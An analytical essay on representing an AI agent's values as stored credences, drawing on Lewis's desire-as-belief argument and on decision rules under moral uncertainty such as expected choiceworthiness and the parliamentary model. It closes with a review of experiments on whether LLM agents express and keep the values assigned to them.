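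For the office agent, 0.6 could then be the probability that a clever and fully informed version of its designer would want it to protect private data. This gives the number a definite meaning and makes it clearer what counts as evidence, such as what the designer has said about similar cases. But MacAskill and colleagues object that someone can be certain what such an advisor would approve of and still wonder whether it is right. They argue that Lenman's account captures only uncertainty about facts. A company might accept that, because it may only want an agent that predicts its designer well, but the value node would then be a factual node about the designer.

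Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, looks to mixed feelings for the missing feature. Spinoza compared vacillation between contrary emotions to doubt, and Makins asks whether critics of non-cognitivism have overlooked this.

### Storing importance separately

Many formal systems avoid the problem by storing importance and leaving doubt out. Typically, the designer gives each value $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the program scores an action $a$ by how well it serves each value:

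$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_i f_i(a)$$

Here $f_i(a)$ is 1 if the action fully serves value $i$ and 0 if it doesn't serve it at all. With a weight of 1 for metric units and 50 for honesty, the silent conversion scores 1 and the true quotation scores 50. Zhang and colleagues' value scores are broadly like these weights, because they represent how much a person cares about security or hedonism. Li and colleagues' five-part node has no part that represents a value's importance.

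Weights and credences may both be numbers between 0 and 1, but only the ratios between weights matter, so halving every weight changes no decision. Halving every credence changes what the agent believes. An agent that thought deception was very probably wrong, at 0.9, would now think it probably isn't wrong, at 0.45. Similarly, a weight of 0.1 on honesty means that honesty counts for little, while a credence of 0.1 in "Do not deceive the user" means the agent has a credence of 0.9 that the principle is mistaken.

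The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness multiplies credence by importance when an agent acts, but a program that stores only the product to save space cannot work out how new evidence should change it. Suppose "Do not harm insects" has a credence of 0.1 and an importance of 0.9, while "Use metric units" has a credence of 0.9 and an importance of 0.1. Both products are 0.09. If each value then gets an argument that doubles its odds of being correct, the insect credence rises to 0.18 and its product to 0.16, while the metric credence rises to 0.95 and its product only to 0.095.

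### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis argued that problems arise even in the simplest account of how credence relates to desire. This account ignores importance, assumes that things are either good or not, and treats the agent's credence that something is good as the strength of its desire for it.

Lewis (1988), in *Desire as Belief*, defends a view he takes from David Hume: desires move us, and beliefs only tell us how to serve them. His imagined opponent holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Lewis writes $C$ for a person's credences, $V(A)$ for how much they desire that $A$ be true, and $A^\circ$, or "A-halo", for the claim that $A$ is good. The opponent's thesis is then

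$$V(A) = C(A^\circ)$$

A designer who stores a value as a credence and uses the credence as a motive has, in effect, adopted this thesis.

Lewis works within a version of decision theory in which $V(A)$ is an average over the ways $A$ could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if $A$ were true. If $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ are possibilities of which exactly one holds, then

$$V(A) = \sum_i V(A \wedge E_i)\, C(E_i \mid A)$$

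The calculation of $V(A)$ already supposes that $A$ is true, so Lewis concludes that learning $A$ should leave $V(A)$ unchanged. Later authors call this requirement invariance. For instance, to work out how much you would like to win a prize, you imagine having won it, so the news that you have won shouldn't change the answer.

Standard updating, or conditionalization, replaces each credence with the credence conditional on what the person has learned. After learning $A$, their credence that $A$ is good is therefore $C(A^\circ \mid A)$. By the thesis, this is now also their desire for $A$. By invariance, their desire hasn't changed, so

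$$C(A^\circ \mid A) = C(A^\circ)$$

The probability that $A$ is good must therefore not depend on whether $A$ is true. A person's credences can satisfy this condition and then violate it after ordinary learning.

Let $A$ be "The personal details are gone from the file". The office agent starts with four equally likely cases. A colleague then says that either the details are gone or it would be good if they were, and the agent trusts the colleague completely.

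| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Details gone, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Details gone, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Details still there, but their removal would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Details still there, and their removal would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, the agent's credence that removal is good is 1/2, both overall and supposing that the details are gone. After it, the overall credence is 2/3, but the credence supposing that the details are gone is still 1/2. If the agent opens the file and finds the details gone, its credence that removal is good falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This is reasonable, because the missing details are enough to make the colleague's remark true, so the remark no longer supports the claim that removal is good. But by the thesis, the agent's desire for the details to be gone must also fall from 2/3 to 1/2, merely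 because it has learned that they are gone.

Something has to go, and Lewis keeps conditionalization and drops the thesis.

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) notes that the gap between desire and credence can be large and can go in either direction, so it doesn't help to say that the two roughly match. If the agent had begun with a 10% credence that the details were gone and the same 50% credence that removal was good, the colleague's remark would have raised its credence that removal was good to 91%. Its credence that removal was good, supposing the details were gone, would still have been 50%.

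### Replies to Lewis

Huw Price proposed in 1989 that desire for $A$ should equal the credence that $A$ is good *given that A is true*, or $V(A) = C(A^\circ \mid A)$. In the example this is 1/2 throughout, and the conflict disappears. In the reconstruction given in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell 2017), Lewis answered that Price's formula amounts to measuring every desire against one claim, that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same starting credences and the same evidence would then all have to want the same things, a much stronger doctrine than the one Lewis set out to refute. Campbell replies that the claim can differ from person to person.

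A designer can set this dispute aside, since designers can give two agents different standards of goodness. Price's formula has a practical drawback, though. After the colleague's remark, the file would show 2/3 for "Removing the details is good" while the agent acted on 1/2, so anyone who checked only the stored number would misjudge what the agent was going to do.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof fails on its own terms. He claims that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the credence that $A$ is good must already be the conditional credence that something good obtains given $A$. Learning $A$ could then never make that credence differ from the degree of desire for $A$. Lewis's earlier work on conditionals weakens this argument, because he argued there that no proposition's credence can always match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell concedes that Lewis could rely on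 that work, but calls it controversial and says that doing so would be a different argument.

Hájek and Pettit question the proof's assumption that $A^\circ$ remains the same proposition while the agent's credences change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", the proposition can change, because the content of the sentence depends on the speaker's state of mind. They find the same flexibility in some theories of right action. If the right option is the one with the best results by the agent's own expectations, the content of the claim that an option is right changes with those expectations. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy to be worth celebrating.

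This solution would be awkward for value nodes because the sentence "Removing the details is good" would stay the same in the file while its meaning changed. A rise in credence from 0.6 on Monday to 0.7 on Tuesday might then not be a change of mind about any single claim. Hájek and Pettit discuss a related worry, that two people who each report only their own approval don't really disagree. They answer that the two can still have something to discuss if we assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

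Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, offer the reply that is easiest to build into a program. They split each possible world into its facts, $\phi$, and its values, $\nu$, and make the two independent:

$$P(\phi, \nu) = P_{\text{fact}}(\phi) \times P_{\text{value}}(\nu)$$

Learning a pure fact then never changes the credence in a pure claim about value. The thesis and invariance can both hold if the agent applies them to purely factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter. The office agent can open any number of files without causing a problem, but the colleague's remark causes one because it mixes fact and value.

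A fact is often also evidence about value. If the data protection officer has removed the details from a file, for example, that is some evidence that removing them is good, since the officer is supposed to know when to remove them. An agent that learns about values from what people do therefore can't treat facts and values as independent. Bradley and List would give up invariance in these cases. They argue that if $A$ being true is evidence that $A$ is good, it is no surprise that learning $A$ makes us want it more.

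Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) also criticize Invariance, arguing in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. But dropping Invariance does not rescue the simple thesis, because they also refute every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and then consider ways to avoid it. One is to switch to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. Another is to claim that Lewis's refutation applies only to extremely idealized agents. If so, it would not count against the thesis for any agent anyone might build.

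Degrees of goodness, which Lewis left out, may matter more than any of these repairs. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) holds that a rational person desires something in proportion to its expected goodness. If removing the details has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, the desire has a strength of 6. Broome says this is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. It also keeps Smith's certitude and importance separate. However, in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) shows that this thesis too can hold alongside three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so the question remains open.

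Lewis's result therefore rules out an agent that stores its credence that $A$ is good, uses that same number as the strength of its desire for $A$, satisfies invariance, and conditionalizes on whatever it learns. An agent can still have credences about values that affect what it does. A designer can avoid the conflict by storing how good each outcome would be separately from how probable it is.

The update rules of Yang and colleagues and of Akbar and colleagues don't conditionalize over all of an agent's nodes together. An agent built on either could have inconsistent credences without anyone noticing, so there is reason to look for odd behaviour after remarks that mix fact and value.

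### Goals as beliefs

Lewis's opponent tried to turn desires into beliefs about what is good, whereas active inference, a neuroscientific theory of the brain and behaviour, turns them into beliefs about what will happen. In this theory, an agent with a goal holds an artificially high credence that the goal will come true, then acts to make that credence accurate. Even raising an arm starts with a prediction that the arm will rise, which the agent's nerves and muscles then make true.

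This would give a reason beyond convenience for storing values and facts in one format. It also takes seriously the idea that a credence of 0.9 is a forecast of how the agent will act. People seem to use beliefs about themselves this way, as when someone's conviction that they are now a non-smoker helps them refuse a cigarette.

Choosing the number is difficult. Suppose the office agent thinks there is a 95% chance of avoiding a leak if it removes the personal details and a 45% chance if it doesn't. It expects to remove them half the time, so its credence in "No data will leak" is 0.70. The designer fixes that credence at 0.9 to make it a goal. The agent can restore consistency by expecting to remove the details 90% of the time, since $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.9$. That is an improvement, but an agent that wanted to prevent leaks would remove the details every time, whereas this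 one expects to leave them in 10% of the time because the designer chose 0.9.

If the designer fixes the credence at 0.99 instead, no behaviour can make it accurate, because the highest probability any behaviour can achieve is 0.95. The agent can become consistent only by changing its other beliefs, so too strong a goal produces wishful thinking, such as deciding that unedited files hardly ever leak.

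One possible repair is to push the goal's credence gently upwards without fixing it. Evidence constrains the 95% and 45% but not the agent's expectation about its own action, because the agent will do whatever it expects to do. The push therefore moves that expectation to 100%, and the credence in avoiding a leak settles at 0.95. The weaker the push is relative to the evidence, the less it distorts the agent's factual beliefs. This argument is informal, and nobody has yet shown that the repair works across a large network of beliefs.

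Value nodes pose a further problem because, unlike "No data will leak", a value such as "Protect users' private data" isn't a forecast. The nearest forecast is "I will protect users' private data", and the agent's own lapses count as evidence against it. If the agent stored this forecast with counts of 2.4 for and 1.6 against, a single lapse would lower the credence from 0.6 to 0.48. If the agent then acted on 0.48, it would lapse more often and lower the credence further. A person who breaks a promise can conclude that they did wrong without concluding that promises matter less. To allow for that difference in a value node, the program should record lapses separately from the credence.

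### Whether LLMs have credences

None of these readings requires the LLM itself to have credences, because the number is stored in a file. But it would be useful to know whether the model has its own confidence in the value, which could agree or conflict with the stored number.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to LLMs generally mean it literally, as a claim about an internal state that, together with utilities, causes behaviour, and not just as a convenient summary of the model's choices. The most direct evidence for such states comes from probes, small networks that other researchers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true. But Keeling and Street note that this doesn't show that the state is a belief, since a desire whose strength happened to correlate with truth would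 give the same result. Nor does it show that the state comes in degrees. A probe for values would face a further problem, because training it would require moral sentences already labelled true or false.

Counting the model's choices is no simpler. An LLM assigns each possible next token $k$ a raw score $x_k$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using a setting $T$, the temperature:

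$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose the office agent's model chooses between the single tokens "remove" and "send", and picks "remove" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. The same model picks it 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is the least arbitrary choice, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credences.

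## How much more should an agent act on a value when its credence rises?

The answer depends on the agent's decision rule, which turns its stored credences into a choice. Philosophers have compared such rules for people who don't know which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask which option a rational and morally conscientious person would prefer, given their credences. Their cases mostly involve rival theories, at most one of which can be true, so the credences add up to 1. The office agent can accept both of its values, so its credences of 0.6 for privacy and 0.9 for speed can add up to more than 1.

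Some rules also require the stakes for each value, meaning how much better one action is than the other if that value is correct. Suppose the designer sets the stakes at 10 for privacy and 4 for speed. Removing the personal details first is then 10 units better if the privacy value is correct, and sending the file immediately is 4 units better if the speed value is correct.

The agent could act on the value with the highest credence, or on every value above a threshold, such as 0.7. It could also pick a value at random, with probability proportional to its credence. Or it could maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each value's credence by its stakes and choosing the action with the highest total. The table shows what happens as the credence in privacy rises while the credence in speed stays at 0.9.

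| Rule | Privacy at 0.6 | Privacy at 0.8 | Privacy at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest credence | Sends unchanged | Sends unchanged | Removes details |
| Threshold of 0.7 | Sends unchanged | No answer, as both values pass | No answer, as both values pass |
| In proportion to credence | Removes details 40% of the time | 47% of the time | 51% of the time |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Removes details | Removes details | Removes details |

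### Acting on the value with the highest credence

For moral theories, this rule is called My Favourite Theory. Under it, an agent should do what is permissible according to the theory in which it has the most credence. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require comparing the stakes of different theories.

Its critics think stakes should matter. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 51% sure that option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% sure that A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Choosing A seems reckless. An office agent with credences of 0.90 for speed and 0.89 for privacy would risk a leak to save an hour if it acted only on the value with the higher credence.

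What the rule recommends also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids the killing. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each 30%. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids the killing, though she has learned nothing that bears on whether to kill.

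Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014 by proposing that you treat two theories as one only if you are certain that they will never differ on what you should do. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ only in rare cases, but the proposal counts them separately, so she must follow utilitarianism even when it conflicts with all 98 versions. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) answers that if the 98 versions clearly belong together, then there is a good way to group theories that the rule can use.

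Gustafsson nevertheless abandons the rule, for a reason that matters to any agent with changing credences. Suppose you have a credence of 50% in each of two theories and are about to read an argument that will raise one of them to 60%. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory tells you to be bold whichever way the argument goes. But if either theory is in fact correct, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value of being bold is

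$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

You would do better by playing safe every time, and you can know this in advance without knowing which theory is correct. The calculation doesn't involve comparing the two theories' units. Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which the choice you face doesn't depend on the argument. In that version, following the rule yields 5.3 and playing safe yields 6.

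You could avoid the loss by making a plan before you read the argument and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that your later choices would then depend on options you can no longer take.

A related rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the action most likely to be permissible. It avoids the counting problem because it adds up the credences of all theories that permit the same action. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares it with other rules using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrate welfare matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong.

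Pork pie would please Kira most, and it is the only permissible choice on her favourite theory. Linguine with clams has a 50% chance of being permissible, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for lentil curry. But if animals matter, or if pork is forbidden, much more is at stake than Kira's enjoyment, so a rule that accounts for stakes would plausibly favour the curry. My Favourite Option does not account for these stakes, and it also recommends the bold option every time in Gustafsson's case.

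### Acting on every value above a threshold

A threshold rule is easy to program and audit, like the earlier rule that removes the option "send unchanged" when the privacy credence is above 0.5. But when two conflicting values both pass the threshold, as privacy and speed do at 0.5, the agent needs another rule to choose between them. A small rise in credence can also greatly change what the agent does, such as a rise from 0.69 to 0.71 when the threshold is 0.7.

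Thresholds can also make an agent cycle endlessly between options. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three principles for ranking ways to send a file. From best to worst, the first ranks them email, courier, company portal; the second, courier, portal, email; and the third, portal, email, courier. The agent is then two-thirds sure that email is better than courier, that courier is better than the portal, and that the portal is better than email. If it switches whenever it is at least 60% sure that another method is better, it will never stop switching.

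A threshold of 70% would prevent this, but four options and four such principles can produce the same circle at 75%. Gustafsson compares such requirements to supermajority voting, which produces the same paradoxes as majority voting, only less often.

The best reply is that a designer may care more about predictability than about getting every case right. A company might reasonably want a guarantee that its agent never sends out home addresses while the privacy credence is above 0.5. Such a company should choose the threshold for each value separately and set it lower where mistakes would be worse.

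### Acting in proportion to credence

In the third row of the table, privacy has a 40% chance of deciding what happens, which is 0.6 divided by the sum of 0.6 and 0.9. This rule comes closest to the assumption that an agent acts on a value more as its credence rises, since every increase has some effect. The objection is that randomizing sometimes picks the worse option. By the designer's figures, removing the details is worth 6 in expectation and sending the file unchanged is worth 3.6, so removing them only 40% of the time is worth 4.56 on average.

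A better case for proportionality comes from the parliamentary model. Bostrom (2009) presented it in *Moral uncertainty* as a rough metaphor that he was developing with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a majority cannot simply ignore everyone else.

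Suppose the office agent has 40 delegates for privacy and 60 for speed, and ten files to send this week. One contains home addresses and nine contain only work email addresses. Without a deal, the speed delegates can expect to lose the lottery on four files. The privacy delegates could offer to vote for speed on the nine work-address files in return for every vote on the home-address file. The speed delegates would then lose only one file, and the privacy delegates would be certain to protect the home addresses. If leaking the home addresses is 20 times as bad as leaking one file of work addresses, both sides gain.

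Bostrom avoids the drawbacks of randomizing by having the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the result, while the agent always takes the action with the most votes. The prospect of a lottery gives the majority a reason to make deals. If there is only one file and two possible actions, however, the delegates have nothing to trade, so the agent follows the majority and sends the file unchanged.

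Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply formal bargaining theory to the model. Bargaining can show that the privacy delegates care more about home addresses than about work addresses. But unless privacy and speed share a scale, it cannot show whether the privacy delegates care more about home addresses than the speed delegates care about an hour's delay.

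### Weighing credence by stakes

Expected choiceworthiness needs that shared scale. If $c_i$ is the credence in value $i$, and $s_i(a)$ is how choiceworthy action $a$ is if that value is correct, the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i\, s_i(a)$$

For the office agent, removing the details first scores $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and sending the file unchanged scores $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. So the agent removes the details, although it is much less sure about privacy than about speed.

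Raising the speed credence to 1.0 brings the second total to only 4, so the choice stays the same. With speed at 0.9, the choice changes only when the privacy credence falls below 3.6/10, or 0.36. Raising the privacy credence from 0.6 to 0.8, or from 0.1 to 0.3, therefore doesn't change what the agent should do with this file. In effect, the rule gives privacy a threshold too, but this threshold depends on the stakes, so it would be lower for a file of medical records.

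LLMs don't always choose the same action in the same situation, so a smoother rule may describe an actual agent better. A logistic choice rule turns the difference between the two totals into a probability:

$$P(\text{remove details}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(6-3.6)}}$$

The slope $k$ sets how sharply the agent responds to the difference. With a slope of 1, the agent has a 92% probability of removing the details, which falls to 88% when speed rises to 1.0. Raising the privacy credence from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the probability from 17% to 60%, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 increases it only from 92% to 99%. A small response to a change in credence could therefore mean either that the agent ignores the credence or that it was already far from the point where its choice would change.

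The right slope also depends on the units of the stakes. If the designer wrote the stakes as 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4, the same slope would make the agent remove the details almost every time.

MacAskill and colleagues' main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness is that moral uncertainty should be treated like other uncertainty. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of pi is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, but if you haven't worked it out, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They also imagine someone who is certain that she shouldn't eat anything that morally counts as a person, but unsure whether a chicken does. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

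Weighing stakes also allows an agent to compromise. In another of their cases, Susan has 50% credence that chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, but an agent following My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option would never choose it.

One objection is that the rule demands too much. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. If you have any credence in his conclusion and think that giving is permissible even if he is wrong, the rule seems to require you to give. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if Singer is wrong, you may have some reason to spend the money on yourself, so it matters how plausible you find his argument. They estimate very roughly that the stakes are more than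 10 times as high if he is right, but perhaps less than 100 times. A credence of 10% would then be enough to make giving the appropriate choice, while a credence below 1% might not be.

A more serious worry is fanaticism, in which a value with a tiny credence and enormous stakes determines the decision. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. If someone added a "Never share files" node to the office agent's private state, with a credence of 0.001 and stakes of 10,000, its total of 10 would outweigh privacy and speed together. In a parliament, such a value would get about one delegate in a thousand, however high its stakes. A designer could instead cap each node's stakes, though the cap would be somewhat arbitrary.

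### Comparing stakes between values

Gustafsson thinks all comparisons of stakes between theories look arbitrary. For example, total utilitarianism measures an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. If one unit of the total counts the same as one unit of the average, average utilitarianism will hardly ever affect a decision, because a single choice seldom changes the average much. Any other exchange rate needs a justification, and neither theory provides one. Gustafsson also rejects the rules that avoid such comparisons, but he has not found a satisfactory way to make them.

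MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often meaningful and that, where they aren't, theories can still be put on one scale in a principled way. One method is to normalize the theories, for example by giving each the same variance across the options. But when the office agent has only two options, normalizing makes the stakes of privacy and speed equal. Its choice then depends only on its credences of 0.6 and 0.9, so it sends the file unchanged. Normalizing over a wider range of choices could preserve the difference in stakes, but someone has to decide which choices to include.

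An agent's designer can make the calculation possible by writing down both stakes, but the numbers still need to be justified. One way to do that is to ask the company how long a delay it would accept to prevent a leak. The answer can be rough, because the office agent makes the same choice until the stakes for speed rise from 4 to about 6.7. But it would reflect the company's priorities, which might not be morally right.

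Splitting a node can distort the stakes as well. Someone might replace the privacy node with separate nodes for home addresses and phone numbers, each with a credence of 0.6. If each had the original stakes of 10, the total for removing the details would double to 12 even though the file had not changed. The new stakes should add up to 10.

### When a higher credence leads to less action

Under expected choiceworthiness, raising the credence in a value never weakens the case for an action that the value favours, as long as the other numbers stay the same. If the value favours the action by 10 units, raising the credence by 0.1 adds 1 unit to the action's advantage. The agent's behaviour won't change if it was already going to take the action.

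The proviso fails if the credences have to add up to 1. Suppose an agent treats two principles as rivals. "Follow the company's privacy policy" favours removing the details by 2 units, and "Never expose anyone's home address" favours it by 8. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the advantage of removing the details is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 5$$

If the credence in following the policy rises to 0.8, the other credence must fall to 0.2, and the advantage becomes

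$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$$

The agent is now surer of a principle that favours removing the details, but it has less reason to remove them. If the delay counted a fixed 4 against removing them, the agent would have removed them before the change but would send the file with the details included after it.

When the credences of two values add up to 1, raising one helps an action only if that value favours the action more strongly than the other value does. If each value is instead paired with its own denial, and the denial gives no reason for the action, raising the credence of any value that favours the action helps it. The same is true of separate nodes like the office agent's, whose credences can change independently.

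Additional options can produce a different kind of reversal. Suppose the contractor could also read the file at the company's office. This option is worth 12 by the privacy value, compared with 10 for removing the details, but -1.5 by the speed value, compared with 0. At a credence of 0.6 in privacy, removing the details wins by 6 to 5.85. At 0.8, reading the file at the office wins by 8.25 to 8. The agent now protects privacy more, but anyone who counted only how often it removed personal details would see the rate drop from 100% to zero.

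### Adjusting credences to the context

So far the agent has used its stored credences unchanged. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that it should adjust them to the situation, because a theory can be more reliable in some circumstances than in others. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that is scarce because the country is under blockade and that could save many diabetics. The right room contains an unconscious patient.

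The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, which here is a single rule that it must fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin because the robot predicts that the blockade will last. But the robot has little time or computing power, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. To account for this, Szabo and Modgil give each theory's evaluation of each action a reliability score $g$ between 0 and 1. They set the score to 0.1 for the utilitarian evaluation of the left room and to 1 for every other evaluation.

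Their cautious rule, *mini*, takes the smaller of the reliability score and the credence, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$c_x(t) = \alpha \min\big(g(x,t),\, c(t)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the action, $t$ is the theory, and $\alpha$ is the rescaling factor. For the left room, the smaller numbers are 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, which are rescaled to 0.2 and 0.8. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Under utilitarianism, saving the left room is worth 1 and saving the right is worth 0. Under deontology, the values are 0 and 3. The expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 for the left room and $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ for the right, so the robot saves the patient.

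The robot would have saved the patient even without the adjustment, since the original credences give the insulin 0.6 and the patient 1.2. The adjustment would have changed the choice if deontology had rated the right room at 1. The original credences would then have given the insulin 0.6 and the patient 0.4, so the robot would have saved the insulin. The adjustment would have lowered the insulin's score to 0.2, and the robot would have saved the patient.

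Szabo and Modgil's other rule, *prod*, multiplies the credence by the reliability scores before rescaling. They call *mini* risk-averse because a high score cannot make up for a low one, but in this example *prod* reduces the credence in utilitarianism further, to 0.13. Under *mini*, a mild doubt can also have no effect, since a reliability score of 0.7 does not lower a credence of 0.6.

Both rules can override a unanimous judgement. In another version of the example, the robot has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two kinds of utilitarianism. The first rates the left-hand room at 1 and the right-hand room at 0, and the second rates them at 4 and 3, so both favour the left. The only reliable evaluation is the 3, which comes from a simple rule about saving lives. Using *prod*, the robot gets 2.2 for the left-hand room and 2.61 for the right, so it chooses the right-hand room.

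Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups can disappear or reverse in the combined data. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. The main reason was that women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

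But the rescaling seems to cause the problem here. The two evaluations of the left room are equally unreliable, so rescaling restores the original credences and the room scores as high as it would if there were no doubt. For the right room, rescaling shifts credence towards the theory with the higher rating. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to use either rule.

The robot's doubt is about the blockade, so it could adjust the value of the insulin instead. If there were only a 10% chance that the insulin would be needed, the ratings for the left room would fall from 1 and 4 to 0.1 and 0.4. The theory with the life-saving rule would then favour the right room, and the robot would have no unanimous judgement to override.

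The office agent can treat its doubt about the file the same way. If its credence that the file contains addresses is 0.8, the expected stakes for privacy fall from 10 to 8. Removing the details then scores $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$, still more than the 3.6 for sending the file unchanged. The privacy credence stays at 0.6, but the agent would now send the file unchanged if that credence fell below 0.45, rather than 0.36.

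## Does changing a stored value change what the agent does?

A decision rule can specify what the office agent should do at each credence, but a language model may not follow even a sensible rule. Only an experiment can show whether changing a sentence or number in the agent's private state changes its action.

Changing a stored value might change what an agent says, how easily others talk it out of the value, or what it does in a task. One of these can change without the others. The office agent could argue well for privacy, resist the contractor's arguments against it, and then attach the file with every address still in it. Comparing agents with and without a value can show that the value has some effect. But to find out whether an agent does more for the value at a strength of 0.8 than at 0.6, the experimenter has to vary the strength in steps.

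### Expressing a value in conversation

Stored opinions strongly affected what agents said in the studies by Akbar and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. But their prompts described a stance on the exact proposition under discussion. A value node has to affect decisions that its sentence doesn't mention, such as what to do with a particular customer file.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (*The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, 2026) gave agents general values and had them discuss specific topics. They based 1,238 agents on respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers beliefs and attitudes internationally, and placed each agent at either end or in the middle of two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and participation.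 Each agent's prompt also contained personal details such as age, country, religion and job, along with a randomly chosen communication style.

Pairs of agents then held about 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the use of AI in recruitment. After each one, the program stored a summary of the discussion and its likely effect on the agent's values, and included this in later prompts. Each agent therefore had a private state that changed from one conversation to the next.

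An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each agent's first two conversations and rated the values the agent expressed on two five-point scales. The table shows how often these ratings matched the assigned values under the stricter of two scoring rules. It also shows results for 82 agents whose prompts contained values but no personal details, and how many agents in the full group later drifted.

| Model | Matched, with personal details | Matched, values only | Drifted later, with personal details |
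|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 68% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 39% | 6.4% |

Fewer than half of the agents with full descriptions expressed their assigned values even at the start. Also counting a neutral rating as a match for an agent at one end of a dimension raised the figures only to 53%, 48% and 37%.

The personal details seem to have interfered with the model's use of the values in the prompt. When told that someone is an elderly farmer from a particular country, a model may rely on its general picture of such people instead. But Atif and colleagues chose the 82 agents to cover every combination of values, so this smaller group may have had a different mix of values from the full group, which could explain part of the improvement.

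A persuasive communication style also raised the odds of failure, about threefold with Gemini and Gemma and fivefold with GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that the aim of winning the argument competes with the assigned values. An instruction to keep the contractor happy might similarly weaken the office agent's privacy value.

Agents in the middle of a dimension failed more often than agents at either end. Atif and colleagues assigned 20% of agents to the middle of both dimensions, but the judge put only 13% there with GPT-4o and about 7% with Gemma. The share with traditional and survival values grew from 10% to between 18% and 39%, depending on the model. The scoring may have exaggerated this, because two of the five ratings match each end of the scale and presumably only one matches the middle. Still, the Context-Value-Action experiments also found that models can turn moderate values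 into extreme ones.

The low drift figures are limited evidence that the agents' values were stable. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two. Agents had about six conversations on average, so roughly a third of the material appeared on both sides of the comparison. Low drift also doesn't mean that agents kept their assigned values, because most had never expressed them, and an agent that ignores its values throughout shows no drift.

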